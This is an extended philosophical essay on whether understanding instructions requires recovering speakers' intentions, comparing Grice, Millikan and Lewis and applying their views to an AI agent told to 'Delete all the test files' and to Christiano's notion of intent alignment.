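# Understanding Instructions Without Recovering Intentions: Anti-Intentionalist Accounts of Comprehension and Intent Alignment

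## What it means to recover the intention behind an instruction

In the philosophy of language, intentionalism is the view that meaning and understanding depend on what speakers intend to communicate. Paul Grice gave the view its classic form in 1957. Other philosophers, among them Ruth Millikan, David Lewis and Ludwig Wittgenstein, explain understanding wholly or partly by conventions, training in a shared practice, or a kind of perception. Anti-intentionalism is any view that denies that speakers' intentions play the part Grice gave them. The dispute began with human speakers and hearers, but it now also concerns AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language, because the people who build and use these systems want them to do what users mean.

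A user working in one project folder types "Delete all the test files" to an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on the user's computer. The computer also holds a colleague's test files in a different folder, and the agent has permission to delete those too. The instruction doesn't specify which folders "all" covers. Linguists call the narrowing of such words domain restriction, and it is common in ordinary speech. For example, a host who announces that everyone has arrived is talking about the guests. An agent that reads "all" as widely as the word allows will delete the colleague's files, and most people would say that it had misunderstood. An intentionalist can explain the misunderstanding by saying that the user meant the files in the project folder and the agent failed to recognize this. How good this explanation is depends on what it is for a user to mean one set of files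 rather than another.

### Grice's analysis of speaker meaning

Grice (1957) began *Meaning* by separating two uses of the verb "mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. Grice wanted to explain this second kind of meaning. He thought that the basic case was speaker meaning, which is what a person means by an utterance on a particular occasion, and he counted gestures and drawings as utterances.

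Grice's method was to propose a condition for meaning something, look for a case that met it even though nobody meant anything, and then add to the condition. Suppose that to mean something is only to intend to produce a belief. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder intends the detective to believe that its owner is the murderer, but he has not told the detective so. Grice therefore required that the speaker also intend the hearer to recognise the intention. This condition is still too weak. Herod, presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist, openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but she can see this from the head itself, and he has not told her so.

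The remedy came from comparing a photograph with a drawing. Someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man behaving too familiarly with Mrs X. The photograph would have made Mr X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will have that effect only if he takes the person showing it to be informing him of something, and not to be doodling. So the hearer's recognition of the intention has to do some of the work. Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, sets out the resulting analysis in three clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance if and only if the speaker intends:

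1. the utterance to produce a certain response in the hearer, for example a belief;
2. the hearer to recognise the intention in clause 1;
3. this recognition to be at least part of the hearer's reason for the response.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) meets all three. A driver has stopped at a junction at night, and an oncoming driver flashes her lights at him. She intends him to believe that his lights are off and to recognize that she intends this. He has no other evidence about his lights. He reasons that she would not want him to believe they are off unless it were true, and he believes it for that reason, as she intended.

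The same analysis applies to asking someone to act, except that the intended response is an action rather than a belief. Grice imagined wanting an avaricious man to leave the room. Throwing a pound note out of the window would get him to go, but the thrower would not mean anything by it, because the man's recognition of the purpose plays no part in his leaving. Pointing to the door does mean something, because the gesture is intended to work through that recognition. The same difference separates a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way from one who stops it by waving. In 1968 Grice revised the response specified in clause 1. He now held that the speaker of an imperative directly intends the hearer to form an intention to do the thing, and has the ulterior intention that the hearer then do it.

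On the revised analysis, the user in the example intends the agent to form the intention of deleting certain files, intends the agent to recognise this, and intends that recognition to be part of the agent's reason. The range of "all" depends on which files the user's intention concerned. If it concerned the files in the project folder, the user meant those files, although the instruction doesn't mention a folder. Suppose instead that a user says nothing to any agent and fills up the disk, knowing that a clean-up program removes test files when space runs low. The files disappear, but this user has not asked for anything. All three clauses of the analysis describe the speaker, so what the user meant does not depend on whether the agent grasped it.

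One may doubt that the user had any intention about the folder, since the colleague's files probably never crossed the user's mind. Grice anticipated a similar doubt. He disclaimed any wish to fill our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he thought that explicit plans about what to convey were rare. When speakers have no such plan, we presume that they intend what people normally convey by the words, and if that leaves two possibilities open, we look to the context. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. By these criteria, the user intended the project's files. But these are only criteria for ascribing an intention, and Grice said he did not hope to solve the puzzles about what intending is. His account therefore doesn't explain what the intention consists in when, as here, the speaker never considered the alternative.

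Philosophers have also found counterexamples to the clauses themselves. In one, Rachel has forgotten an acquaintance's name, and Roger says "Rose". He surely means that the name is Rose, but clause 3 fails because he expects the sound of the name to jog her memory whether or not she thinks about his intentions. Conversely, Stephen Schiffer described speakers who satisfy all three clauses but do not seem to be communicating, because they hide one of their intentions from the hearer. He therefore required that speaker and hearer both know of the relevant intentions, each know that the other knows, and so on. Such cases have led to a long series of amendments, but they matter little for a typed instruction, whose writer is neither hiding an intention nor jogging the reader's memory. For these instructions, it is enough to define a communicative intention as an intention to affect a hearer partly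 through the hearer's recognising that very intention.

### The request and the purpose behind it

Users usually want something beyond what they ask for. This one may want disk space, a clean copy of the project to send to a client, or a fresh start on tests that no longer work. Grice excluded such purposes from what a speaker means, counting only what he called the primary intention. If a speaker intends one effect to lead to another without any further recognition by the hearer, the second effect is not part of what the speaker meant. Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, describes this relation in terms of plans. A person who says "buy me a drink" intends the hearer to form an intention to buy the drink, and adopts that communicative intention as a means of getting a drink.

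The agent can therefore get either the request or the purpose right while getting the other wrong. It might delete the files the user meant without knowing why the user wanted them gone. Or it might guess correctly that the user is short of space and delete some old log files but leave the tests alone, which serves the purpose but ignores the request. Intentionalists and their critics disagree about the request, and purposes enter that argument as evidence, as they did with the pump. If the user has just complained that the project is too large to upload, that supports the narrow reading of "all" more than a complaint that the whole machine is full would.

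Recanati, unlike Grice, leaves even compliance out of the communicative intention. He argues that a speaker can ask for something without intending the hearer to do it or to form an intention to do it. A tester might type "Delete all the test files" to find out whether the agent will stop and ask for confirmation, hoping that it will. The tester has still asked it to delete the files. For Recanati, the speaker need only intend, roughly, to give the hearer a reason to believe that the usual conditions of a request hold, such as the speaker's wanting the thing done. That reason may be a poor one, and the speaker may know that the hearer has better evidence to the contrary. This proposal fits the tester better than Grice's clauses do. On either view, an agent can understand an instruction perfectly and still refuse to carry it out.

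### Three claims about intentions and understanding

"Understanding requires intentions" can be a claim about any of three matters:

1. *Meaning*: the speaker's communicative intention fixes what the utterance means.
2. *Process*: hearers understand an utterance by representing the speaker's communicative intention, which is to say by intention recovery.
3. *Correctness*: a hearer has understood correctly if and only if the hearer's interpretation matches what the speaker intended to communicate.

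Grice's clauses support the claim about meaning, at least for what a speaker means on an occasion. His expositors differ on whether he also thought that speakers' intentions fix what words and sentences mean in the language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* presents this as his central ambition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a persistent mistake to think that he completely reduced sentence meaning to intentions, since the 1957 paper only suggests such a reduction and the 1968 paper relies on notions that resist it. The example needs only the modest claim that the user's intention fixes what the user meant. Even on that claim, speakers cannot mean whatever they like. A user who knows English cannot sensibly type "Delete all the test files" intending the agent to run them, because the user could not hope that the agent would recognise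 that intention.

Grice was cautious about whether hearers actually reason their way to a speaker's intention. People seem to understand most sentences at once, without reasoning about the speaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as showing how a hearer could reason "in principle if not in fact". Harris goes further, holding that a specialised language system in the mind delivers an incomplete representation of the effect the speaker intends, and that the capacity for mindreading, which represents other people's beliefs, desires and intentions, has to complete it. From "he lives in Montana", the language system identifies only some male individual, and mindreading works out which one. For "Delete all the test files", the language system would deliver an intention to delete all the test files within some range, and mindreading would supply the range. Harris also denies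 that the meanings of words reduce to speakers' beliefs and intentions. Millikan, by contrast, denies that hearers need any beliefs about speakers' intentions.

Someone can hold the claim about meaning and reject the other two. Suppose the agent has a fixed habit of touching only the folder in which the user is working, and represents nothing about the user. The user still meant the project's files, and the agent responded suitably without recovering an intention. Now suppose the user privately meant only the files made that morning and gave no sign of it. A defender of the claim about meaning will say that the user meant only those files, but she can add that an agent which cleared the folder understood the instruction correctly, because the proper standard is what a competent hearer would make of those words in that setting.

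One can also accept the claim about process alone. Suppose the company that owns the machine has a rule that instructions to an agent cover only the open project. Under that rule, a user who types the sentence with the whole machine in mind has told the agent to clear one folder. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a poker player who says "check" while intending to bet has checked. Griceans usually reply that such acts belong to the study of institutions and are marginal to communication. But even someone who thought all instructions worked like the poker player's "check", and so rejected the claims about meaning and correctness, could still believe that hearers think about what the speaker is after, perhaps because that is the quickest way to find out which rule applies.

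Someone can accept the claim about correctness on its own. An engineer might judge the agent only by whether it deleted the files the user intended it to delete. She may think that the conventions of English fix what the instruction means, so that strictly it covers every test file on the machine. She may also know that the agent keeps to one folder out of habit. She uses the user's intention only to judge results. Much practical talk about whether a system "understood" an instruction seems to be of this kind, and it doesn't commit anyone to a view about what happened inside the system.

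### From text prediction to an assistant that tries to help

Developers build a system like the agent in stages. They first train a base model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text, on an enormous quantity of writing until it predicts well. A base model that receives "Delete all the test files" may continue with the next item on a to-do list or with a complaint from a programmers' forum, since either could follow that sentence in its training text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and is adjusted to make the high-scoring kinds more likely. The scores come from human raters, another model or an automatic check. An agent's responses include commands, which a surrounding program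 carries out. Knowing that a model was trained this way isn't enough to tell whether it represents what users mean or has only learned which responses go with which requests.

People often want the finished system to have intent alignment. In the usual formulation, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), an AI system A is aligned with an operator H (its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts) when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano called this property "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, just as a devoted human assistant can. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because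 it is trying to do what H wants, under that description, although buying apples is not what H wants. By the same reasoning, an agent that deleted the colleague's files because it sincerely took the user to mean the whole machine would be aligned but badly mistaken, while an agent that cleared the right folder with no concern for what the user wanted would not be aligned.

The definition seems to presuppose intention recovery. To try to do what the user wants, under that description, an agent apparently has to represent the user as wanting something. Its main evidence is the instruction, which is evidence of what the user wants because of what the user meant by it. So the agent must first work out what the user meant. Christiano's account of asking questions supports this reading. He says an aligned system decides whether to check with the user by weighing how much the user is likely to care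 about the matter, how confident it is in its current guess, and how annoying the question would be. A question would be a small annoyance compared with the risk to a colleague's files. But an agent that weighs these things already has a guess about what the user wants and some measure of how far to trust it.

The argument has two weak steps. The first concerns "what H wants", which covers more than communicative intentions. It also includes the purpose behind the request and wishes the user never expressed. An agent could learn about those from the user's other behaviour, and so could try to do what the user wants without recovering what the user meant by a particular sentence. The second weak step concerns "trying". Christiano admits that it is unclear how intention and motive apply to an AI system, and he finds "what H wants" even more troublesome. If trying requires an inner representation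 of the user's wishes, a model that follows instructions without one is not intent-aligned, however well it behaves. If trying does not require one, it could consist in something else, such as a trained tendency to stay within the open project and ask before going outside it.

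## Millikan's example of hearing that it is raining

Rain falling on a roof sounds different from rain falling on snow or water, but in each case a listener can hear that it is raining. Ruth Millikan holds that someone who hears a friend say "It's raining!" also hears that it is raining, through the medium of language. Pierre Jacob (2015), in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, quotes a 2004 passage in which she lists English alongside the roof, the snow and the water, and says that rain sounds different again in French or German. People recognise rain through a roof without having any beliefs about the roof. Millikan thinks that they usually learn about rain from a remark in the same way, without beliefs about the words or what the speaker intends.

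If she is right, hearers do not normally understand speech by recovering speakers' intentions, so the Gricean claim about process is false of most conversation. But the comparison does not explain how the words "It's raining" came to carry information about the weather. Rain makes its sound on a roof through physical causes alone, whereas a person can say "It's raining" on a dry day, and English speakers might have used those sounds for something else. Millikan explains the connection using a notion of function drawn from biology.

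### How a form of words gets its function

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) takes the function of a type of thing to be, roughly, whatever things of that type have done that explains why they keep being reproduced. In one of her examples, the eyeblink reflex, the eye closes whenever an object comes too near. Many of these blinks keep nothing out, but the ones that do keep something out explain why animals still have the reflex, so keeping things out is its function. A thing can therefore have a function that it usually fails to perform.

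The same idea applies to language. Speakers rarely copy whole sentences, but they copy words and grammatical patterns from older speakers and from their own past use. They keep using a pattern because it has often enough had an effect on hearers that they want again. Hearers keep responding in the usual way because they have often enough gained by it. *Millikan, meaning and minimalism* (Borg, 2018) quotes Millikan's example of the word "dog". Speakers will stop using it to draw attention to dogs if it never works, and hearers will stop thinking of dogs when they hear it if speakers never use it to convey anything about dogs. The word's stabilising function is the effect that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it in the usual way.

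The stabilising function of the indicative pattern, to which "It's raining" belongs, is to produce true beliefs in hearers. Suppose a woman comes in wet and says "It's raining" to her husband, who takes an umbrella. He has gained by believing her, so he is likely to believe such remarks again. She wanted him to know about the rain and her words told him, so she is likely to use them again. Over many such exchanges, the habit of saying the words in wet weather and the habit of believing them support each other, but only if enough of the remarks are true. Millikan points out that nobody could learn to understand a language if too many of the sentences they heard in it were false.

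A speaker may use the pattern for a purpose of her own. Jacob compares this to using a screwdriver, whose function is to turn screws because that is why people keep making screwdrivers. Someone using one also gives it a more specific purpose, such as driving a particular screw into a particular plank. A speaker's purpose can conflict with the function of the words, as when someone says "It's raining" on a dry evening to keep a guest from leaving. It can also go beyond that function, as when someone says it to turn down a walk. Millikan accepts that when a speaker's purpose goes beyond the words' function, her intention can give that particular utterance an additional function. So Millikan denies that speakers' intentions fix what words mean in a public language, but accepts that they help fix what a speaker means on a particular occasion.

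### Conventions without mutual knowledge

English speakers could have used other sounds to report rain, so their use of these is conventional. David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that people keep to because others do, and he required them to know this about each other. Millikan, in *Language Conventions Made Simple*, requires much less. She counts a pattern as conventional if people reproduce it partly because of precedent, and not just because it works better than the alternatives. They need not conform regularly or have a reason for conforming. Moore (2013) likewise argues that accounts like Lewis's overstate what a person must know to take part in a convention, and that people can learn by imitation what they do need to know.

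Jacob reports Millikan's example of the flag on an American mailbox. A householder who has put letters in the box leads by raising the flag, and the postman follows by collecting them. A new postman could learn his part by finding letters in the boxes with raised flags, without considering what any householder believes or expects him to believe. On Millikan's view, a remark about the weather has the same structure, in which the speaker leads by making the remark and the hearer follows by believing it. She concludes that believing what one hears is itself a conventional act.

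It is less clear how hearers acquire their half. Young children can copy how people speak, but they can't observe how people understand, so, as Millikan says, "they don't watch how other people understand and then copy". She answers that speakers and hearers adjust to each other. Children learn responses that fit what adults say to them, and the adults speak as they do because earlier listeners responded in those ways. The psychologist Michael Tomasello objected that adjusting to someone else's behaviour isn't arbitrary, and so isn't conventional. Once householders raise flags over full mailboxes, it is sensible for the postman to stop at the flags. Tomasello is right about the postman's habit on its own, but the pair of habits is arbitrary, since a lowered flag would have served as well, and Millikan is describing how precedent spreads the pair.

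### From the remark to the belief

Millikan also needs an account of what happens in a hearer's mind. She starts from natural signs, such as tracks in the ground. A certain track is a sign of quail in one wood but of pheasants in the next, where pheasants leave tracks just like it. An animal that keeps to the first wood can use the track to find quail without thinking about anyone's mind. Millikan calls the setting in which a sign carries certain information its domain. This sense of "domain" is different from the range of things that a word such as "all" covers on an occasion.

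Her chapter *Direct Perception Through Language* describes a longer chain. At her home, a certain sound heard from the bedroom shows that the dehumidifier has come on, which shows that a power cut is over. A child might hear this sound simply as the power coming back, without knowing that a dehumidifier makes it. In the rain example, the rain affects the hearer through a speaker who notices it, comes to believe that it is raining, and says so. Millikan proposes that the hearer can likewise go straight from the words to a belief about the rain, without thinking about the speaker's belief or intention.

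She calls this step translation and distinguishes it from inference. In an inference, the hearer would first believe that the speaker had said certain words, and perhaps that she wanted him to believe something, and would then reason from these beliefs to a conclusion about the weather. In translation, the hearer replaces the sentence with a belief that has the same content. Nick Trakakis, in a review of her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of a father learning that his son Johnny is home. He might see Johnny come through the door, hear him shout, or hear his wife say "Johnny's home". Millikan holds that the psychological processing is equally direct in each case. She compares understanding a speaker to looking through binoculars, which people can do without thinking about what is inside them.

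As Trakakis says, whether the processing really is equally direct is a question for psychology. Millikan's main evidence is that understanding is usually automatic. She also argues that an intention the hearer hasn't represented cannot have caused his understanding, even if he could work it out on reflection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies from Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernández. The first is that Grice described the task hearers perform, not the steps they take. Two machines may both double a number, for example, although one multiplies it by two and the other adds it to itself. This reply defends Grice, but only by giving up the claim about process. The second reply, which is more damaging to Millikan, is that hearers may attribute intentions unconsciously, in which case the ease of understanding is poor evidence that they don't. By 2017 Millikan allowed that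 some inference might underlie understanding that seems automatic. This inference need not be about the speaker, so the concession doesn't commit her to mindreading.

Millikan's claim that we perceive the world through speech differs from John McDowell's view that we perceive what people say. McDowell holds that someone who knows the language can hear what a speaker is saying without inferring it from the sounds. The hearer then perceives a fact about the speaker, namely that she is saying that it is raining. Casey O'Callaghan argues that we don't hear meanings. He thinks that learning a language changes which speech sounds we hear, and that this can explain why familiar speech sounds so different from foreign speech. Millikan's account doesn't require us to hear meanings, because her hearer can be aware only of the rain, just as a rabbit can recognise a fox without representing the pattern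 the fox makes on its retina. If the speaker is lying about the rain, McDowell's hearer still perceives what she is saying, while Millikan's hearer has something more like an illusion.

### Requests, orders and the hen's food call

The stabilising function of the imperative is to get hearers to comply. Millikan's overview *The Language - Thought Partnership* lists this function alongside those of the indicative, which is to produce true beliefs, and the interrogative, which is to elicit true answers. Speakers keep using imperatives because hearers often enough do what the sentence describes, and hearers keep complying because they often enough benefit. As with blinking, the imperative can have this function even if people ignore many imperatives.

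Millikan calls imperatives directive representations and reports descriptive ones, and explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as a record of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag's contents when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is a record. But Millikan thinks that some signs are both directive and descriptive, and she calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One example is a hen's food call, which brings her chicks to eat. It directs them to a place and also describes that place as having food, since coming to the call benefits them only if there is food there. The call leads directly to the action, without the chicks needing to form a belief about food,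 consult a desire to eat and draw a conclusion.

She finds such signs in human language too. "We don't eat peas with our fingers" both describes what people do and tells a child what to do. "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp", said as a strict order, has the function of giving the soldier an intention without a decision in between. A team leader who tells a new agent "We clear out the test files before a release" may be using a sentence of this kind. But "Delete all the test files" is an ordinary imperative, which Millikan treats as directive. She says that a purely directive representation has to combine with representations of facts before it is of any use, so her account doesn't require the agent to act as automatically as a chick.

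Gloria Origgi and Dan Sperber argued that the function of an imperative can't be compliance, because a hearer may understand a request perfectly and decline it. They placed the function earlier, within comprehension. Jacob grants that Millikan can reply that an imperative may have the function of producing compliance and still fail to perform it on a particular occasion. But he thinks she must then regard a refusal as a breakdown in communication, since the hearer has not done his half of the conventional act. This doesn't follow, because an explanation of why people keep using imperatives need not also define what it is to understand one. Millikan can say that a hearer has understood a request once he has translated it into a representation of what to do, whether or not he does it. An agent that refused to delete files that had no backup would then have understood the instruction, even though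 the instruction had failed to perform its function.

### Jacob's doubts about perceiving through language

Jacob doubts that understanding speech is a form of perception. Someone who sees a cup on a table in good light also sees its shape, size and colour, and where it is in relation to himself. Someone in the next room who is told that there is a cup on the table learns none of this. Millikan conceded the difference in 2004, noting that ordinary perception can guide action because it shows where things are in relation to the perceiver. The difference doesn't refute her claim, which is about how directly a hearer arrives at a belief, not how much the belief contains. The child who hears the power come back also learns very little about the power supply. But because the hearer in the next room lacks this information, he may have to find out which table the speaker is talking about, a problem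 that doesn't arise for someone looking at the cup.

Requests are harder for Millikan to treat as perception, because "Delete all the test files" does not report a fact that the hearer could perceive. Jacob asks whether she would accept that understanding a report is perceiving what it is about, while understanding a request is intending to do whatever is most likely to comply with it. The second claim would make it impossible to understand a request and refuse it. Millikan's 1995 paper suggests another way to bring requests closer to perception. She proposed that perception is itself pushmi-pullyu because it presents opportunities for action, as when a person sees a gap as a way through. But being asked to go through a gap is different from seeing one, and a user can ask an agent to delete files that don't exist. Jacob's objection to treating the understanding of requests as perception therefore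 succeeds. Millikan can still claim that the hearer of a request translates the words without reasoning about the speaker, since that claim never depended on calling the result perception.

Jacob's remaining doubt is that people tell each other things nobody can perceive, such as that there is no greatest integer, or that democracy is the worst form of government except for the others. In *Unicepts*, Millikan (2025) discusses Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but wrote about clouds, the sound of a trumpet and the colour red. Millikan concludes that people can think of the same thing in quite different ways. She suggests that Keller had a unicept of clouds (Millikan's term for a person's own means of collecting information about something), and that language could supply it with information that other people get by sight. This answer works well for clouds, which some people can see, but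 helps little with integers, which nobody can. Test files don't raise this problem, since an agent can list a folder and open the files in it.

### Rain in Chicago and a sleeping household

Jacob's most serious objection, which he takes from Recanati, concerns expressions whose range varies with the occasion. A woman in Paris who says "It's raining" on the telephone may mean that it is raining in Chicago. "Everyone is asleep" may be about one household. "John's book" may be the book he wrote, bought or lost. In each case, Jacob says, the relevant range or relation is the one the speaker has in mind, so the hearer has to represent some of the speaker's beliefs or assumptions.

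Millikan discussed expressions like these in 2004, and Borg quotes remarks that suggest an answer, although Millikan was not replying to Jacob. When a surgeon says "Scalpel!", the setting determines by convention who is to do what with the scalpel. Millikan held that convention similarly makes "It's raining" a remark about the place where the speaker says it. If someone says "It's raining!" and, when asked where, answers "In Tahiti", we take it as a joke, according to Millikan, because English speakers cannot report distant rain that way. Borg replies that the exchange would be quite normal between two people in Britain who are about to fly to Tahiti, one of whom is reading the world weather in a newspaper. Her example and Jacob's telephone call show that convention does not tie the words to the speaker's location.

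A better reply would tie the words to the topic. Borg takes Millikan to explain words such as "that" by what the speaker is focusing on, which depends on such things as the direction of her gaze, the topic of conversation and the objects nearby. If the woman in Paris has been describing her sister's garden in Chicago, a hearer who keeps track of the topic will think of Chicago. Jacob's argument moves too quickly because, even if the range is the one the speaker has in mind, the hearer may find it by following something that reliably goes with what she has in mind, as an animal finds quail by following tracks. To show that hearers need mindreading, Jacob would need cases in which they understand the speaker even though the topic and the surroundings suggest the wrong interpretation.

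Borg has a different worry, about how to divide up the settings. For Millikan the meaning depends on the function and the function depends on the setting, but she gives no independent way of saying where one setting ends and another begins. Grice imagined telling a stranded driver that there is a garage around the corner, which conveys that the garage is open. The same sentence in a list of a village's facilities doesn't convey this. "Open" is part of what the sentence conventionally means if the setting is "conversations with drivers who have run out of petrol", but not if the setting is "English". If settings are divided finely enough, almost any reading would count as conventional. This is a serious problem for the claim that convention fixes the range of "everyone". It is less serious for the claim about process, since a hearer may respond well to new cases even if there is no fact about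 where the settings divide, though someone would still have to explain how the hearer does it.

Millikan was more cautious in *Beyond Concepts* (2017). Borg quotes a passage in which Millikan writes that "Peter's book" means only a book that bears some relation to Peter. The phrase prompts the hearer to identify the particular relation, which is "being talked about but not semantically identified". Borg finds similar comments there about restricted quantifiers such as "everyone". This brings Millikan close to Harris, who thinks that the language system delivers an incomplete representation, though she disagrees with him that completing it takes mindreading.

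### What young children can do

Both sides have looked for evidence in studies of children. Millikan appeals to experiments such as the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Asked where Sally will look for it, most three-year-olds point to the box, although Sally can't know it is there. Millikan concludes that children of this age have no concept of belief. Since they understand speech well, she argues, understanding speech can't depend on that concept. She accepts that they can recognise what a speaker's action is aimed at and what the speaker is attending to, and thinks this is enough for understanding when child and adult share a goal.

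Jacob rejects the test as a measure of what children can represent, citing an experiment by György Gergely and colleagues (2002) on fourteen-month-olds. A woman looked the infants in the eye, spoke to them in the tone people use with babies, and said that she was cold. She then switched on a light box by touching it with her head. When her hands were free, 69 per cent of the infants used their heads too. When she was holding a blanket around herself with her hands, only 21 per cent did, and most used their hands. Later work found that this difference disappeared if the demonstrator gave no signal that she was addressing the infants. Jacob infers that the infants took the woman to be showing them something, and so were sensitive to communicative intentions long before the age at which children pass the Sally-Anne test.

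The experiment shows that infants notice both whether an adult is addressing them and whether she had an easier way to do what she did. They may not represent her as intending them to recognise an intention, because eye contact might just prompt them to copy whatever is unusual in what follows. The experiment also concerns learning by demonstration, so it does not show how a practised speaker understands "Everyone is asleep". Psychologists still disagree about how early children represent other people's beliefs, so neither Millikan nor Jacob can rely much on this evidence.

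### Precedents for "all the test files"

In Millikan's terms, "Delete all the test files" combines forms that people have used many times. Programmers working on a project ask each other to delete all the logs or all the temporary files, and deleting those files only from that project has usually served both parties. Colleagues who deleted everyone's files would soon stop getting such requests. When someone is wiping a laptop before selling it, the same words have a different history, and "all" covers the whole disk. Millikan says that "Hit me!" at a blackjack table is a different construction from the same words used to ask for a punch, and she could say the same of these two requests to delete files. The agent then has to tell which kind of request it has received. It can use the open folder and the earlier messages to do this, without representing the user's communicative intention.

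Appealing to precedent has an advantage over Grice's account. The user probably never thought of the colleague's files, so it was hard to say what the user's intention to exclude them consisted in. Precedent can exclude the files whether or not the user thought of them. The appeal to precedent also doesn't depend on whether an AI system's responses acquire functions of their own in training, because the history that favours the narrow reading is that of human speakers and hearers.

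Borg's problem reappears when precedents conflict. Suppose the user has the project folder open but began the session by complaining that the whole disk was full. The request then fits two precedents, tidying a project and freeing space on a machine, and Millikan gives no rule for choosing between them. An agent could decide by considering what the user is trying to achieve. Millikan can allow this, since she thinks that even small children keep track of a shared goal without representing beliefs. But the agent would then rely on something about the user's mind as well as on precedent.

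The case is harder if the user makes a mistake. Suppose the user writes "I'll switch to the old prototype now, it's only scrap", forgets to switch, and then types "Delete all the test files" with the live project still open. An agent that goes by the open folder will delete the wrong tests, though it might have learned from experience to go by the topic of conversation instead and so delete the right ones. But to tell the user what went wrong, it has to represent the user as falsely believing that the prototype is open, which is the kind of belief used in the Sally-Anne test. Millikan has always accepted that adults can think about a speaker's intentions when something interrupts the normal flow of conversation. Her account therefore permits mindreading here, but an agent incapable of it would leave the user unaware of the mistake.

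## Lewis's lantern signals and meaning by convention

On Millikan's account, speakers and hearers can follow a convention without having any thoughts about one another. David Lewis's definition of convention, which she found too demanding, requires such thoughts. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis was answering the philosopher W. V. Quine, who doubted that language could rest on convention at all. Conventions seem to be agreements, and people would have needed a language to agree on the first conventions of language. Lewis replied that people can arrive at a convention without agreement, and he explained how with a theory of the problems that conventions solve.

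### Coordination problems and conventions

In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people then dialled, or both waited, they were not reconnected. Residents settled into a pattern in which the original caller rang back and the other waited. Having the older of the two ring back would have worked almost as well. Each person's best choice depended on what he expected the other to do.

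Lewis calls this a coordination problem. Two or more people each have to choose an action, the result depends on all their choices, and their interests largely coincide. At least two combinations of choices are equilibria, where nobody could have done better by changing only his own choice. Lewis also requires that nobody would want anyone else to change alone. He imagines party guests who like to dress as most people do but also enjoy sneering at a few who don't. When everyone dresses alike, no guest wishes he had dressed differently, but the nasty ones wish their enemies had, so Lewis denies that their way of dressing is a convention.

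His first definition has three clauses. A regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if, each time the situation arises:

1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform to it;
3. everyone prefers to conform provided that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity solves it.

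As Lepore and Stone explain in *David Lewis on Convention*, the full definition also requires that the members could have followed a different regularity instead, and that all of this is common knowledge among them. Philosophers usually take common knowledge to mean that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Lewis's version is weaker, requiring only that some evident state of affairs gives everyone reason to believe these things. He wanted the common knowledge condition to exclude, for example, drivers who each keep to the right in the false belief that all the others do so from blind habit.

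A convention can begin without any agreement. People who face a coordination problem for the first time may solve it by luck or by choosing an option that stands out, and their success sets a precedent. The next time, each expects the others to follow the precedent and so has a reason to follow it too. When they all follow it, their expectations grow stronger.

### The sexton and Paul Revere

Lewis's best-known example of signalling comes from the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see what the British troops are doing. Paul Revere can't, but he can warn the countryside. The sexton hangs no lantern in the belfry if the troops stay at home, one if they set out by land and two if they set out by sea. Depending on the signal, Revere goes home, warns people of an attack by land, or warns them of an attack by sea. The history was a little different, since according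 to the Concord Museum, Revere arranged the signal himself before he crossed to Charlestown, and it was meant to inform the patriots there.

In the general structure that Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe in *Communication and Representation* (2020), a sender perceives the state of the world but can only produce signs, and a receiver can act but perceives only the signs. Each needs a rule that covers every case. The sender's rule, *s*, turns states into signals, and the receiver's rule, *r*, turns signals into acts. If *F*(*t*) is the act both want in state *t*, the two rules form a signalling system when *r*(*s*(*t*)) = *F*(*t*) for every state *t*.

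The smallest version of the game leaves out the possibility that the troops stay at home. The British are equally likely to come by land or by sea, the sexton hangs one lantern or two, and Revere prepares a land or sea defence. Both men score 1 if the defence fits the attack and 0 if it doesn't. Each man has four possible rules, so there are 16 pairs of rules. The table gives the average score for each pair.

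| Sexton's rule | Land defence for one lantern, sea for two | Sea defence for one lantern, land for two | Always land defence | Always sea defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lantern for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two lanterns for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always one lantern | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always two lanterns | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two pairs that score 1 are the signalling systems. In the two that score 0, the sexton follows one code and Revere the other, so every defence is wrong. In the remaining twelve, either the sexton hangs the same lanterns whatever he sees or Revere prepares the same defence whatever he is shown, and the defence is right half the time.

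Both signalling systems are equilibria, because either man would do worse by changing his rule alone. The four pairs in which both men ignore their evidence are also equilibria. If Revere always prepares for a land attack, the sexton gains nothing by varying the lanterns, and if the lanterns never vary, Revere gains nothing by watching them. But Lewis would not count these pairs as conventions, since either man could switch to another rule without doing worse. If we restore the third possibility, each man has 27 rules, and only 6 of the 729 pairs are signalling systems.

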